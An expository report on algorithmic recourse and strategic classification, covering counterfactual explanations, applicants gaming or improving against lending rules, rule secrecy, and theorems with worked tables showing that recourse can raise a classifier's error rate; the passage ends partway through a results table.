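# Recourse, strategic responses and accuracy in algorithmic decision-making

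## What recourse is and how accuracy is measured

Lenders, employers and public agencies often use automated rules to approve or refuse people based on recorded facts about them. Algorithmic recourse is a way for someone who has been refused to get approved instead. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives an example of a kind that has since become standard, in which a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year and tells her that she would have been approved if she earned £45,000.

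She can act on that by finding a better-paid job, taking a second one, or arranging for money to pass through her account so that her income only looks higher. Any of these would change the data the rule uses, and probably the bank's answer. But not all of them would change her ability to repay, and the rule's accuracy depends on that ability. This report calls her the applicant and the bank the institution. The same two roles exist when the decision concerns a job interview or a welfare benefit.

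### Three paths to a changed decision

The applicant need not change anything about herself if the bank's record is wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because her recorded debt-to-income ratio is too high, but the figure is out of date or contains a clerical error. Aisha needs the bank to correct the file and run the application again. An applicant whose file is accurate but incomplete has a third option. She can appeal to a person and offer evidence that the rule doesn't consider, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, and in some cases the law entitles her to such a review. Researchers usually use the word "recourse" only for changes to the applicant's own features, meaning the recorded facts about her, and say she is contesting a decision when she disputes the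 record or the judgment.

Huang and Grote distinguish recourse from contesting by whether the person wants to change a future decision or a past one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish them by what the applicant believes. A person who seeks recourse accepts that she would not have repaid, and wants to change both the decision and whether she would repay. A person who contests the decision maintains that she would have repaid. The distinction by belief is more useful for questions of accuracy, because a successful correction or appeal removes a mistake without changing the applicant. Recourse does change the applicant, so the bank ends up applying its rule to someone different from the person it refused.

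A person also needs different information for each path. Advice for recourse has to name things she can change, whereas strong grounds for contesting a decision often involve things she cannot, such as race or age. Wachter and colleagues proposed one type of explanation for both purposes, and suggested that applicants could use it to check their data for mistakes. Huang and Grote doubt that it works well for finding mistakes, and they seem to be right. Aisha discovers the error only if her explanation happens to mention her debt ratio, but she could check every entry if the bank showed her the file.

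### Thresholds and errors

A classifier is a rule that sorts people into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Scoring systems commonly do this in two steps. They estimate, from an applicant's features $x$, the chance $p(x)$ that she will meet the standard (repay the loan), and they approve her if that chance reaches a threshold. The decision boundary is the set of feature values at which refusal turns into approval. With income as the only feature, it is a single number. Take 100 imaginary applicants and a bank that approves from £45,000 upwards:

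| Yearly income | Applicants | Would repay | Would default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £25,000 | 20 | 2 | 18 | Refuse |
| £25,000 to £34,999 | 20 | 5 | 15 | Refuse |
| £35,000 to £44,999 | 20 | 8 | 12 | Refuse |
| £45,000 to £54,999 | 20 | 13 | 7 | Approve |
| £55,000 and over | 20 | 18 | 2 | Approve |

Of the sixty people the bank refuses, fifteen would have repaid (false refusals), and of the forty it approves, nine will default (false approvals). Risk is the expected loss of a rule over a population, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$, where $f(X)$ is the decision, $Y$ the true outcome and $\ell$ the penalty for a mismatch. Under 0/1 loss, where the penalty is 1 for any mistake and 0 for a correct decision, risk is the share of people the rule gets wrong, here 24 in 100. A real bank could compute only part of that figure, since it never finds out whether the people it refused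 would have repaid.

No other income threshold in the table gives fewer than 24 mistakes. Approving from £35,000 gives 28, and approving from £55,000 gives 30. A rule with the lowest possible risk on a given population is Bayes-optimal, and under 0/1 loss such a rule approves whenever the chance of success is at least one half. A Bayes-optimal rule can still make many mistakes. Here, 24 remain because people on the same income differ in whether they repay.

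0/1 loss also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which few lenders would accept. A bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment is in effect treating one false approval as being as bad as four false refusals. The choice of weights affects even results that seem obvious. Correcting errors in a file does not help an applicant whose true features all point to default but who would repay. Only further evidence can help her, and Freiesleben and colleagues present a theorem that, for optimal rules, further evidence never raises the expected number of wrong decisions.

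If every mistake counts equally, that guarantee holds only when the threshold is one half. Suppose 200 applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying and the bank requires 80%. It approves them all and makes 30 mistakes. New evidence then splits them into a hundred people with a 75% chance and a hundred with a 95% chance. The bank now refuses the first group, which leaves 75 people who would have repaid worse off. Those refusals and 5 defaults in the second group bring its mistakes to 80. The bank still gains by its own weighting, which counts a default as four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid, because its weighted total falls from 120 to 95.

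### The cheapest change that flips the decision

A counterfactual explanation is the least costly change to an applicant's features that would flip the rule's decision. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, write it as an optimisation problem:

$$x^{\mathrm{CF}} \in \arg\min_{z:\ f(z)=+1} c(x_0, z)$$

The applicant is advised to move from their present features $x_0$ to the feature values $z$ that lead to approval (written $+1$) at the lowest cost. If cost grows with the size of the change, these values always lie on the decision boundary, because going further would add cost without changing the decision. People who follow this advice therefore only just qualify.

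Wachter and colleagues had used a softer version, in which $f$ returns a score and $y'$ is the score the applicant wants:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term penalises missing the target score and the second penalises distance from the applicant's present features $x$. In practice one solves the problem repeatedly, increasing $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. The distance $d$ is the sum of the changes in all the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (the typical gap between people's values and the median). A £1,000 change in income therefore adds little to the distance where incomes vary widely. Minimising a sum of this type tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the advice short.

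The formula does not restrict the change to things a person can do. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a small neural network that predicts first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and an admission test. One Black student with a test score of 28 would have reached the average predicted grade with a score of 33.5 and a different race. This is good evidence that the prediction depends on race, but it is useless as advice because the student cannot change race.

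Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built the missing limits into the problem. They look for an action $a$ that solves

$$\min\ \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+a) = +1,\quad a \in A(x)$$

where $A(x)$ contains only the actions open to a person with features $x$. Age is immutable. A doctorate is conditionally immutable, since a person can gain one but not lose it. The number of credit cards can fall from five to three, though not to half a card. The method covers linear classifiers, which approve when a weighted sum of features is high enough, and it either finds the cheapest action or proves that none exists. A sample list for a refused applicant gives her a choice: cut her credit cards from five to three, bring her debt down from 3,250 to 1,000 dollars, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

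The proof that no action exists matters because some refusals are permanent. Ustun and colleagues point out that a rule may offer recourse at a threshold of 50% and none at 80%. In a simplified version of their constructed example, a rule counts favourable answers to three yes-or-no questions, one of them about something the applicant cannot change. If two favourable answers are enough, every applicant can qualify. If the bank requires all three, an applicant whose fixed answer is unfavourable can never get a loan, and this can happen even when the rule is Bayes-optimal.

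They also audited models that they had trained on real credit data, although no borrower acted on any of the advice. Using records of 30,000 credit-card customers, they trained nine versions of a model under weaker or stronger pressure to use few features. The error on fresh data hardly differed between versions, but recourse did. Everyone had recourse under weak pressure, but as the pressure increased, some people lost it and the median shift required of the rest rose from 20 percentiles in at least one feature to 39. The obstacle was a feature recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted, and a bank could remove it by recording recent defaults instead. In another data set, leaving people under 35 out of the training data raised the median shift required of young adults from 14 percentiles to 66. An institution could thus choose between two rules of nearly equal accuracy without noticing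 that one permanently excludes some applicants.

Limits that apply to people in general may not reflect what a particular applicant can do. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) therefore separates hard from soft constraints for each individual.

### Changing the prediction and changing the outcome

Suppose the applicant reaches £45,000. Her chance of repaying now depends on how she got there, and Fokkema and colleagues define two extreme cases. In a compliant response, her chance becomes $P(Y \mid X)$, the usual chance for someone with her new features $X$. For example, she has found a better-paid job and is as likely to repay as other people on £45,000. In a defiant response, her chance stays at $P(Y \mid X_0)$, the usual chance for someone with her old features $X_0$. For example, a relative pays £1,250 a month into her account and she hands it back in cash. Real responses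 can fall anywhere in between.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) uses the more familiar terms "gaming" and "improvement". A response is improvement if it causes a positive change in the true outcome, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome. For example, opening dummy credit-card accounts to raise a credit score is gaming (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*), while paying off a debt that would otherwise have led to default is improvement. Gaming in this sense need not be dishonest. Fokkema and colleagues avoid the term because someone may follow a bank's advice in good faith and be no more likely to repay afterwards.

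Whether following recourse advice changes the outcome or only the prediction depends on which features the advice concerns. A cause feature helps bring about the outcome, while an effect feature is only a consequence or sign of it. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that uses a model to screen visitors for Covid. Vaccination is a cause feature because it lowers the risk of infection. Coughing is an effect feature, so a visitor who takes cough drops changes the prediction but is just as likely to have the virus.

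Correlations in past data may not show which kind a feature is. Miller and colleagues consider a software company that favours job applicants with many contributions to open-source projects. If contributing builds skill, an applicant who contributes more becomes a better engineer. If skilled people merely tend to contribute more, contributing more only makes her look more skilled. The company's records would show the same correlation in both cases.

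### Before or after, and for whom

Whether recourse makes a rule less accurate depends on when we count the mistakes and whose mistakes we count. In the example of the hundred applicants, suppose that the chance of repayment rises smoothly with income and passes one half at exactly £45,000. All twenty people in the £25,000 to £34,999 band follow the bank's advice and reach £45,000, while nobody else moves. Before they act, the rule makes 24 mistakes. If their response is compliant, ten of them repay and ten default, and the total rises to 29. If it is defiant, five repay and fifteen default, and the total rises to 34. Fokkema and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, recourse increases the risk of a Bayes-optimal rule whether the response is compliant or defiant.

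In the compliant case, false refusals fall from 15 to 10 while false approvals rise from 9 to 19, which a single total doesn't show. The bank collects on 41 loans instead of 31 but also has ten more defaults, so it is worse off if a default costs more than a repaid loan earns. All twenty applicants get their loans, which is good for the ten who repay and possibly worse than a refusal for the ten who do not. The number of people in the hundred who would repay a loan rises from 46 to 51, so the population becomes more creditworthy even though the rule becomes less accurate.

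This arithmetic assumes a fixed rule, but institutions sometimes change their rules. Avasarala and colleagues treat recourse and retraining together, and judge a model by its accuracy on the data that its own recourse advice produces. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) studies institutions with a limited number of places. Once enough people reach the old threshold, such an institution has to raise it, and an applicant who followed the advice exactly can be refused again.

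## How applicants respond to a known rule

Strategic classification is the study of how an institution can choose a rule that allows for the way it expects people to respond. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) set out the basic model in *Strategic Classification*, which begins with an example from school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books at home to decide whom to admit. But books are cheap, and parents who learn of the rule can buy many that nobody reads. The number of books then becomes a much weaker predictor of how well a child will do. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

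### The game

The institution moves first. It publishes a rule $f$, which returns $+1$ for approval and $-1$ for refusal. Each applicant reads the rule and moves from her present features $x$ to the features $z$ that leave her best off:

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{z}\ \left[f(z) - c(x,z)\right]$$

Here $c(x,z)$ is the cost of the change. Approval is worth 2 more than refusal, so an applicant who would otherwise be refused makes the lowest-cost change that gets her approved, provided it costs less than 2. If it costs 2 or more, she changes nothing. The lowest-cost change leads to the same point that a counterfactual explanation would give, so an applicant who knows the rule can work out her own explanation.

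The institution foresees all this and picks the rule that maximises

$$\Pr\left[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\right]$$

where $h(x)$ is the correct decision about an applicant whose original features were $x$. Changing her features never changes the correct decision. Every response in this model is therefore defiant, like the purchase of unread books.

### Raising the bar

Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone who starts at 60 or above will repay while nobody else will. Anyone can easily add up to 10 points to their score without becoming more able to repay. A bank that lends to applicants with scores of 60 or above would make no mistakes if nobody changed their score. But everyone who starts between 50 and 59 raises their score to 60, so a tenth of all applicants get loans that they will not repay.

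The bank can undo this by raising the bar to 70. People who start between 60 and 69 add enough points to get their loans, while people who start below 60 cannot reach 70 and don't try. The bank again makes no mistakes. However, a quarter of the people who would repay now have to spend effort to get a loan they already qualified for, and the effort doesn't make any of them a better borrower.

Hardt and colleagues show that the same method works with many features if costs are "separable", meaning that the cost of a move is the cost of the features one ends up with minus the cost of those one started with. Books fit this description, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Under such costs the institution can rank people by how expensive their features are to acquire and approve everyone above a bar. A more elaborate boundary would gain it nothing, because anyone who can reach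 some approved point can also reach the cheapest one. The institution only has to choose the height of the bar, which it can do by trying each height on past cases and counting the mistakes that would remain after everyone had moved.

For other cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that an institution cannot efficiently find even a rule that no small adjustment would improve, unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. These are worst-case results, and a bank may well find a rule that is good enough for its own applicants.

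The institution also has to know how difficult it is for applicants to change each feature. To see how much a wrong estimate matters, Hardt and colleagues took 7,076 reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assigned a rough difficulty to changing each of 15 features and calculated how spammers would alter their reviews. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier once there was even a little gaming, and this remained true when the assumed difficulties were very inaccurate. The test shows that the method tolerates such errors, but because the spammers' responses were calculated rather than observed, it doesn't show whether people respond as the formula predicts.

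### When some people game better than others

Raising the bar removes every mistake only because everyone can add the same 10 points. The table shows what happens if some people at every score add none.

| Applicants who add points when it pays | Mistakes per 100 with the bar at 60 | Mistakes per 100 with the bar at 70 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 false approvals | None |
| Half | 5 false approvals | 5 false refusals |
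| 40% | 4 false approvals | 6 false refusals |

If half of the applicants respond, the bank makes five mistakes wherever it sets the cutoff between 60 and 70, and its choice affects only which kind of mistakes they are. The bank can't tell whether an applicant with 65 points had them all along or started at 55.

Frankel and Kartik (2019) give a general account of this problem in *Muddled Information*. People differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nothing depended on it, and in their gaming ability. As the stakes rise, observed behaviour reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

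In a companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) ask what an institution should do about it. They consider decisions of degree, such as the size of a credit limit. An applicant with natural score $\eta$ and gaming ability $\gamma$ shows the institution a score of

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where $\beta$ is the weight that the institution gives the score and $m$ is how easy the score is to manipulate. The institution wants its decision to match $\eta$. If $m$ is 1 and the two traits are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, the average squared error comes to

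$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

provided the institution corrects for the average amount of gaming. The first term is the price of giving too little weight to real differences between people, and the second is the price of rewarding gaming.

An institution that takes scores at face value ($\beta = 1$) has an error of 1, which is no better than ignoring them. If it keeps re-estimating the weight from new data, it can settle at a weight of about 0.68, which best fits the data that weight produces and gives an error of 0.32. The error is lowest, at 0.29, when the weight is about 0.59. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the fit, but it gives people less reason to game their scores, which makes the scores more informative.

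The institution has to commit to this, which is difficult because once it uses 0.59, a fresh regression would give it a reason to switch to 0.74. A bank with many competitors probably can't keep to the lower number, since using credit data less than its rivals do puts it at a disadvantage. Frankel and Kartik therefore see their result as a case for government intervention in competitive markets. They also note that the result can reverse if the institution values gaming ability for its own sake, as a college might if students who prepare well for tests also do well in their courses. And gaming need not destroy information if the people whom the institution wants to approve are also those who can most easily raise their scores.

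### Applicants who respond imperfectly

In the basic model, every applicant knows the rule exactly and never miscalculates. If people behaved this way, scores would pile up at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it. In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021), Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt looked for such patterns in earlier research and mostly did not find them. The distribution of American credit scores from 2003 is smooth around 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates. Restaurant ratings on the review site Yelp show no significant jump at the points where the site rounds up to the next half star.

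The credit scores are weak evidence because lenders use different cutoffs and also consider other factors. New York's high school exit exams are better evidence. Scores there clustered just above the pass marks because teachers knew exactly how many points a student was missing and could add them while grading. The clusters disappeared after reforms in 2012 largely stopped this practice. Students also had strong reasons to reach the pass mark, but they could not aim at it as precisely.

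A bank that wrongly assumes a perfect response can do worse than one that ignores gaming. If only 40% of applicants add points, the bank in the example makes four mistakes per hundred with the bar at 60 and six with the bar at 70. All six are refusals of people who would have repaid and did not add points. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a broader result for models in which nobody spends more on approval than it is worth and lowering the bar never causes anyone to lose approval. Among these models, assuming a perfect response leads to the highest bar, and so to the highest social burden, which is the expected amount that qualified people must spend to be approved.

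The assumption also gives a misleading picture of retraining. With the bar at 70, the only applicants left between 60 and 69 are those who never respond, and all of them would repay. A bank that refits its rule to these data lowers the bar to 60, and the gaming starts again. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that no bar is stable if even a tiny share of applicants never responds while everyone else responds perfectly. They propose a model in which each applicant aims at the bar with some random error. In this model, stable bars exist, and the best bar is lower than when everyone responds perfectly.

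Applicants may err in a consistent direction rather than at random. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, study applicants who misjudge how much each feature counts, and find that these misjudgements can leave the institution worse off than skilful gaming would.

### Keeping the rule secret

Many institutions try to prevent gaming by keeping the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubted that this works for long, since rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. In Germany, for example, volunteers donated their data to help reconstruct the secret formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) mention this case in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, which studies what happens when applicants have to guess the rule. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the institution's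 error rate when applicants respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they respond to the actual rule.

Small errors in applicants' guesses about the bar can have large effects. Suppose the bank has raised its bar to 70 but keeps the number secret, and applicants believe it is 68. They are wrong only about people with 68 or 69 points, who make up 2% of applicants. But everyone who starts between 60 and 67 now climbs only to 68, and those at 68 and 69 see no need to move. The bank refuses all of them, a tenth of all applicants, although every one would have repaid. If applicants instead believe the bar is 72, people at 60 and 61 give up, and the bank wrongly refuses only 2% of applicants.

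In this example, secrecy hurts a bank that has already raised its bar against gaming but helps one that has not. If the bank had left its bar at 60 and applicants believed it was 58, nobody who started below 60 would get a loan, and the ten false approvals per hundred would disappear.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that whenever secrecy changes a decision, it turns an approval into a refusal. Secrecy can therefore remove false approvals, but no more than the rule would make if it were disclosed. If the share of people whose decision changes is more than twice the error rate under disclosure, secrecy must raise the error rate.

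They then simulated the effect with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an online lending platform. Each simulated applicant guessed the rule from a sample of other people's decisions. With small samples, the bank's rule was about 9 percentage points less accurate when it was secret than when it was disclosed, and roughly half of the qualified applicants were denied loans they would otherwise have got. With 4,096 decisions to learn from, far more than anyone could gather from friends, the rule was still about 4 points less accurate when secret. One applicant would have got a loan on her real features, but all except one of her contacts on the platform had been turned down. Her guess was so far off that the changes she made led the bank to reject her.

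These figures are limited because the "correct" decisions came from the platform's own risk scores rather than from repayment, and because the simulated bank had already adjusted its rule for gaming. A bank that hasn't made this adjustment may lose accuracy by disclosing its rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured a loss of this kind in a field experiment in Kenya (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020).

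### When the institution gives the instructions

An institution that gives recourse advice tells the applicant one way to get approved, so she no longer has to find one from a published rule or her friends' experience. Her position is then closer to the New York teachers' than to their students', although she may still lack the means to follow the advice. More people will probably respond to such advice than to a rule they have to work out for themselves, and more of them will land exactly on the decision boundary.

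The institution also gains a choice that it does not have in the original game, since it can decide which change to recommend. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, study a bank that makes this choice in its own interest. The bank gives each refused applicant one set of features that would guarantee approval. She knows nothing else about the rule, and follows the advice if approval is worth at least what it costs her. The bank maximises

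$$\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(x)\,(P(y=1 \mid x) - \gamma)\right]$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the chance that it approves someone with features $x$, $P(y=1 \mid x)$ is the chance that such a person repays, and $\gamma$ is now the chance of repayment at which the bank breaks even. The average runs over people's features after they have responded.

From the changes that an applicant would be willing to make, a bank with this aim recommends the one after which she is most likely to repay, rather than the easiest one. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez give the example of a student whose credit-card record implies a 16% risk of default, just above the 15% that the bank accepts. The easiest change is to cut her monthly bill by about $150 and have no more than two months of high spending in six, which would lower her risk to 13%. The bank would rather she cut the bill by about $400, have only one month of high spending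 and pay off slightly more, which would lower it to 11%.

They argue that the more demanding advice leaves the student better off in the long run. That may be true, but she doesn't know that a smaller change would have been enough, so she can't weigh the two options herself.

The conflict of interest grows if the bank can choose its rule and its advice together, because it may then gain by refusing people who are already profitable. In an example from the paper, 10% of applicants are certain to repay, 80% have an even chance and 10% have a 40% chance, while the bank breaks even on an applicant with a 10% chance. If the bank approves the first two groups and advises the third to become like the first, its average gain is 0.5 per applicant. If it also refuses the middle group and gives them the same advice, everyone ends up certain to repay and the gain rises to 0.9. Half of the middle group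 would have repaid without changing, but all of them bear the burden of the change.

Finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard when the bank limits their number, which it might do to stop outsiders from reconstructing its rule. However, a simple method that adds the most useful explanation at each step achieves at least 63% of the highest possible gain for a fixed rule. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested their methods on about 1.3 million LendingClub loans and on the credit-card records that Ustun and colleagues had used, and calculated how people would respond. The bank earned more than if it had given the advice that was easiest to follow, even when applicants shared their explanations. In the credit-card data, most of those who responded became no more likely to repay until the bank changed its rule as well, partly because nobody can erase a history of late payments. The most profitable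 advice for these customers left out everyone over 60, unless the bank reserved some explanations for each age group.

All these gains depend on every response being compliant, whereas in the game of Hardt and colleagues every response is defiant. Either model can justify a stricter rule, but in the game the rule keeps out people who have only changed their numbers, while in Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's model it pushes people to become better borrowers. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez accept that their assumption is likely to fail in practice. For example, the student might cut her bill by $400 by moving the spending to another bank's card. Her risk of default would still be 16%, and the bank would approve her at a small expected loss.

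## When recourse raises the error rate

The student who moves her spending to another card costs the bank money, but a rule can also become less accurate when everybody follows the advice honestly and becomes a better borrower. Fokkema and colleagues, who knew of no earlier work on what recourse does to accuracy, set out when this happens. They compare the risk of a rule $f$ on two populations:

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X_0,Y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(X_0),Y)\right] \qquad\quad R_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim Q}\left[\ell(f(X),Y)\right]$$

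$P$ describes the applicants before anyone gets advice, and $Q$ describes the same people after some of those refused have moved from their old features $X_0$ to new features $X$. The rule affects $R_Q$, the error rate under $Q$, in two ways, because it decides both who gets approved and where the advice sends people. Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful if $R_Q$ is larger than $R_P$, and beneficial if it is smaller. Any gaming that would happen without advice, for example by applicants who guess the rule, is already part of $P$, so the comparison measures only what the advice adds.

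### Moving people to the boundary

Their first theorem concerns a Bayes-optimal rule under 0/1 loss, where people exactly on the decision boundary have an even chance of success. If a bank refuses an applicant with a 10% chance of repaying, it is wrong one time in ten. The smallest change that gets her approved takes her only to the boundary. If her response is compliant, her chance of repaying rises to 50%, and the bank is wrong to approve her one time in two. If it is defiant, her chance stays at 10%, and the bank is wrong nine times in ten.

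The theorem adds this up over everyone who follows the advice. With $B=1$ for a person who receives advice and acts on it, the change in risk $R_Q - R_P$ is

$$\text{compliant:}\quad \tfrac12 P(B=1,\ \text{refused}) - P(B=1,\ \text{refused},\ Y=+1)$$

$$\text{defiant:}\quad P(B=1,\ \text{refused},\ Y=-1) - P(B=1,\ \text{refused},\ Y=+1)$$

The first term in each line is the share of new false approvals, and the second is the share of false refusals that recourse removes. A Bayes-optimal rule refuses only people whose chance is below one half, so the first term is larger than the second if anyone follows the advice. This is true whichever refused people follow it and however one measures the effort of a change, as long as a larger change always takes more effort.

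### A test with two numbers

A more general test follows from the same definitions, although Fokkema and colleagues do not state it in this form. The derivation is short. Suppose that a share $q$ of the refused people who follow the advice would have succeeded anyway, and that their new features normally go with an average chance of success $t$. Before they act, the bank refuses them all and is wrong about $q$ of them. Afterwards it approves them all and is wrong about those who fail. That share is $1-t$ if they comply and $1-q$ if they are defiant. Recourse therefore raises the number of mistakes when

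$$q+t<1 \ \ \text{(compliant)} \qquad\qquad q<\tfrac12\ \ \text{(defiant)}$$

For the twenty applicants who moved up to £45,000 in the earlier example, $q$ was 25% and $t$ was 50%, so the number of mistakes rose from five to ten or fifteen.

This test requires more than making people more likely than not to repay. If the bank was right about 90% of the people it refused, following its advice has to give them a better than 90% chance of repaying before the number of mistakes falls. The more accurate a bank's refusals are, the harder it is for recourse to avoid adding mistakes.

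The result also depends on who responds. A person who complies and moves to the boundary from a 45% chance adds only 0.05 expected mistakes, while one who starts at 5% adds 0.45. People close to the boundary have the least to change, so they are probably the most likely to act, which would keep the increase small. If everyone is equally likely to act, the increase in risk is proportional to the share who do.

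### Two overlapping groups

Fokkema and colleagues work through an example in which half of all applicants would succeed and half would fail. Each applicant has two features. In the successful group these follow a normal distribution centred on $(1,1)$, in the other group one centred on $(-1,-1)$. In both groups each feature has a variance of 1 and the covariance is 0.5. The best rule approves everyone on the successful group's side of a straight line midway between the two centres. Its risk is

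$$R_P=\Phi\left(-\tfrac12\lVert\mu-\nu\rVert_{\Sigma^{-1}}\right)=\Phi(-1.155)\approx 0.12$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and the norm is the distance between the two centres, adjusted for the spread of the data.

If every refused applicant moves to the line and complies, the risk becomes $\tfrac14+\tfrac12R_P\approx0.31$. The first term comes from the half of all applicants who move, half of whom then fail. The second term is the false approvals the bank was already making. If everyone is defiant, the bank approves the whole population unchanged and is wrong about half of it.

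| Per 100 applicants | Before recourse | After, compliant | After, defiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| False refusals | 6.2 | 0 | 0 |
| False approvals | 6.2 | 31.2 | 50 |
| All mistakes | 12.4 | 31.2 | 50 |
| People who would succeed | 50 | 68.8 | 50 |

Fokkema and colleagues also drew a random sample from this population. In that sample, the risk rose from 0.11 to 0.30 when the responses were compliant. If half of the responses were compliant and half defiant, the expected risk would be about 0.41, midway between the results for fully compliant and fully defiant responses.

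The bank no longer refuses anyone, so there are no false refusals, and every mistake is a loan to someone who defaults. In the compliant case, though, the share of people who would repay has risen from 50% to about 69%. The rule makes more errors because half the applicants are now exactly on the line, where their features don't help predict whether they will repay. Most applicants used to be far from the line and easy to judge.

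### Rules that are not optimal

A bank has to estimate its rule from data, so people on the rule's boundary won't have exactly an even chance. The second theorem allows their true chances to differ from one half by $\varepsilon$ on average. Compliant recourse still raises the risk if at least $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ of those who follow the advice would have failed without it. If $\varepsilon$ is 5 percentage points, that means 55% of them, which any reasonably good rule should achieve. In the defiant case, the boundary's position doesn't matter, and the risk rises whenever more than half of those who follow the advice would have failed without it.

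The third theorem covers models that output a probability $g$ instead of a yes or no. The usual training loss for such models is cross-entropy, which is $-\ln g$ if the person succeeds and $-\ln(1-g)$ if she fails. People who follow recourse move to the boundary, where the model outputs 50% and the loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ whether they succeed or fail. Recourse therefore raises the risk if their average loss was below 0.69 before they moved, which means the model did better on them than if it had predicted 50% for everyone. For applicants to whom the model correctly gives a 10% chance, the average loss rises from 0.33 to 0.69.

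This theorem assumes much less about the model than the other two. Its result is the same for compliant and defiant responses, so it is less informative about lending. If two banks' models give every new customer a 50% chance of repaying, the banks have the same cross-entropy loss on those customers, even if all of one bank's new customers default and most of the other's repay.

### A bank that plans for recourse

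A bank that knows it will have to give advice can take this into account when choosing its rule, for example by raising the approval threshold, as in the game of Hardt and colleagues. Fokkema and colleagues show when this exactly cancels the effect of recourse. They call a family of rules invariant under recourse if, for every rule $f$ in the family, exactly one rule $f'$ in the family makes the same decisions with recourse as $f$ makes without it. Suppose everyone within a distance $D$ of the boundary follows the advice and nobody else does. Then the family of rules with a straight boundary has this property, because the bank can shift the boundary by $D$. The family of rules that approve everyone outside a circle has it too, because the bank can add $D$ to the radius. The property fails if two people with the same features respond differently.

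When responses are defiant and the family is invariant, recourse does not change the lowest risk the bank can reach. As in Hardt and colleagues' game, the only effect on applicants is wasted effort, and the bank must also pay for a system that gives advice.

When responses are compliant, the bank can reach a risk of at most

$$\min_f R_P(f)-\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the fall in mistakes when people who were just above the old boundary move up to the new one. The two overlapping groups show how large this can be. Suppose applicants are willing to make a change that takes a person from a 25% to a 50% chance of repaying, or equally from 50% to 75%, but no larger one. The bank can leave its bar at 50% or raise it to 75%:

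| Per 100 applicants, all responses compliant | No recourse | Recourse, bar at 50% | Recourse, bar at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 | 59.9 | 50 |
| False refusals | 6.2 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| False approvals | 6.2 | 11.1 | 5.0 |
| All mistakes | 12.4 | 13.7 | 11.2 |
| People who would succeed | 50 | 51.3 | 51.2 |

In both cases about ten people in a hundred improve, and the number who would repay rises by almost the same amount. With the lower bar, these are people the bank would otherwise have refused, and they now get loans, whereas with the higher bar they are people who would have got loans anyway but now have to improve first. Judged by accuracy alone, the higher bar is better than no recourse and the lower bar is worse, even though the higher bar gets no additional people a loan.

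In *Consequences of Recourse In Binary Classification*, a plain-language summary of the work, Fokkema (2023) calls this result unfortunate because it makes getting a loan more difficult. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, strict institutions that offer recourse and also try to detect cheating can lead applicants to improve rather than cheat, leaving all sides relatively well off. The two results are compatible because detection discourages the defiant responses that make recourse useless in Fokkema and colleagues' model.

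### Simulations on invented and real data

Fokkema and colleagues tested ten models on three invented data sets with two features each. Moons consists of two interlocking half-circles, Circles of a ring of failures around a smaller ring of successes, and Gaussians of two clouds of different shapes. They also used three real data sets: Census, where the favourable outcome is a high income, and two collections of credit records, HELOC and Credit. Everyone the model refused followed the advice, and every response was compliant. These are some of the results, with the method of Wachter and colleagues supplying the advice for the real data:

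| Data | Model | Mistakes per 100 before | Mistakes per 100 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | Logistic regression | 13 | 32 |
| Moons | Largest neural network | 3 | 26 |
| Gaussians | Boosted trees | 14 | 35 |
| Circles | Boosted trees | 18 | 27 |
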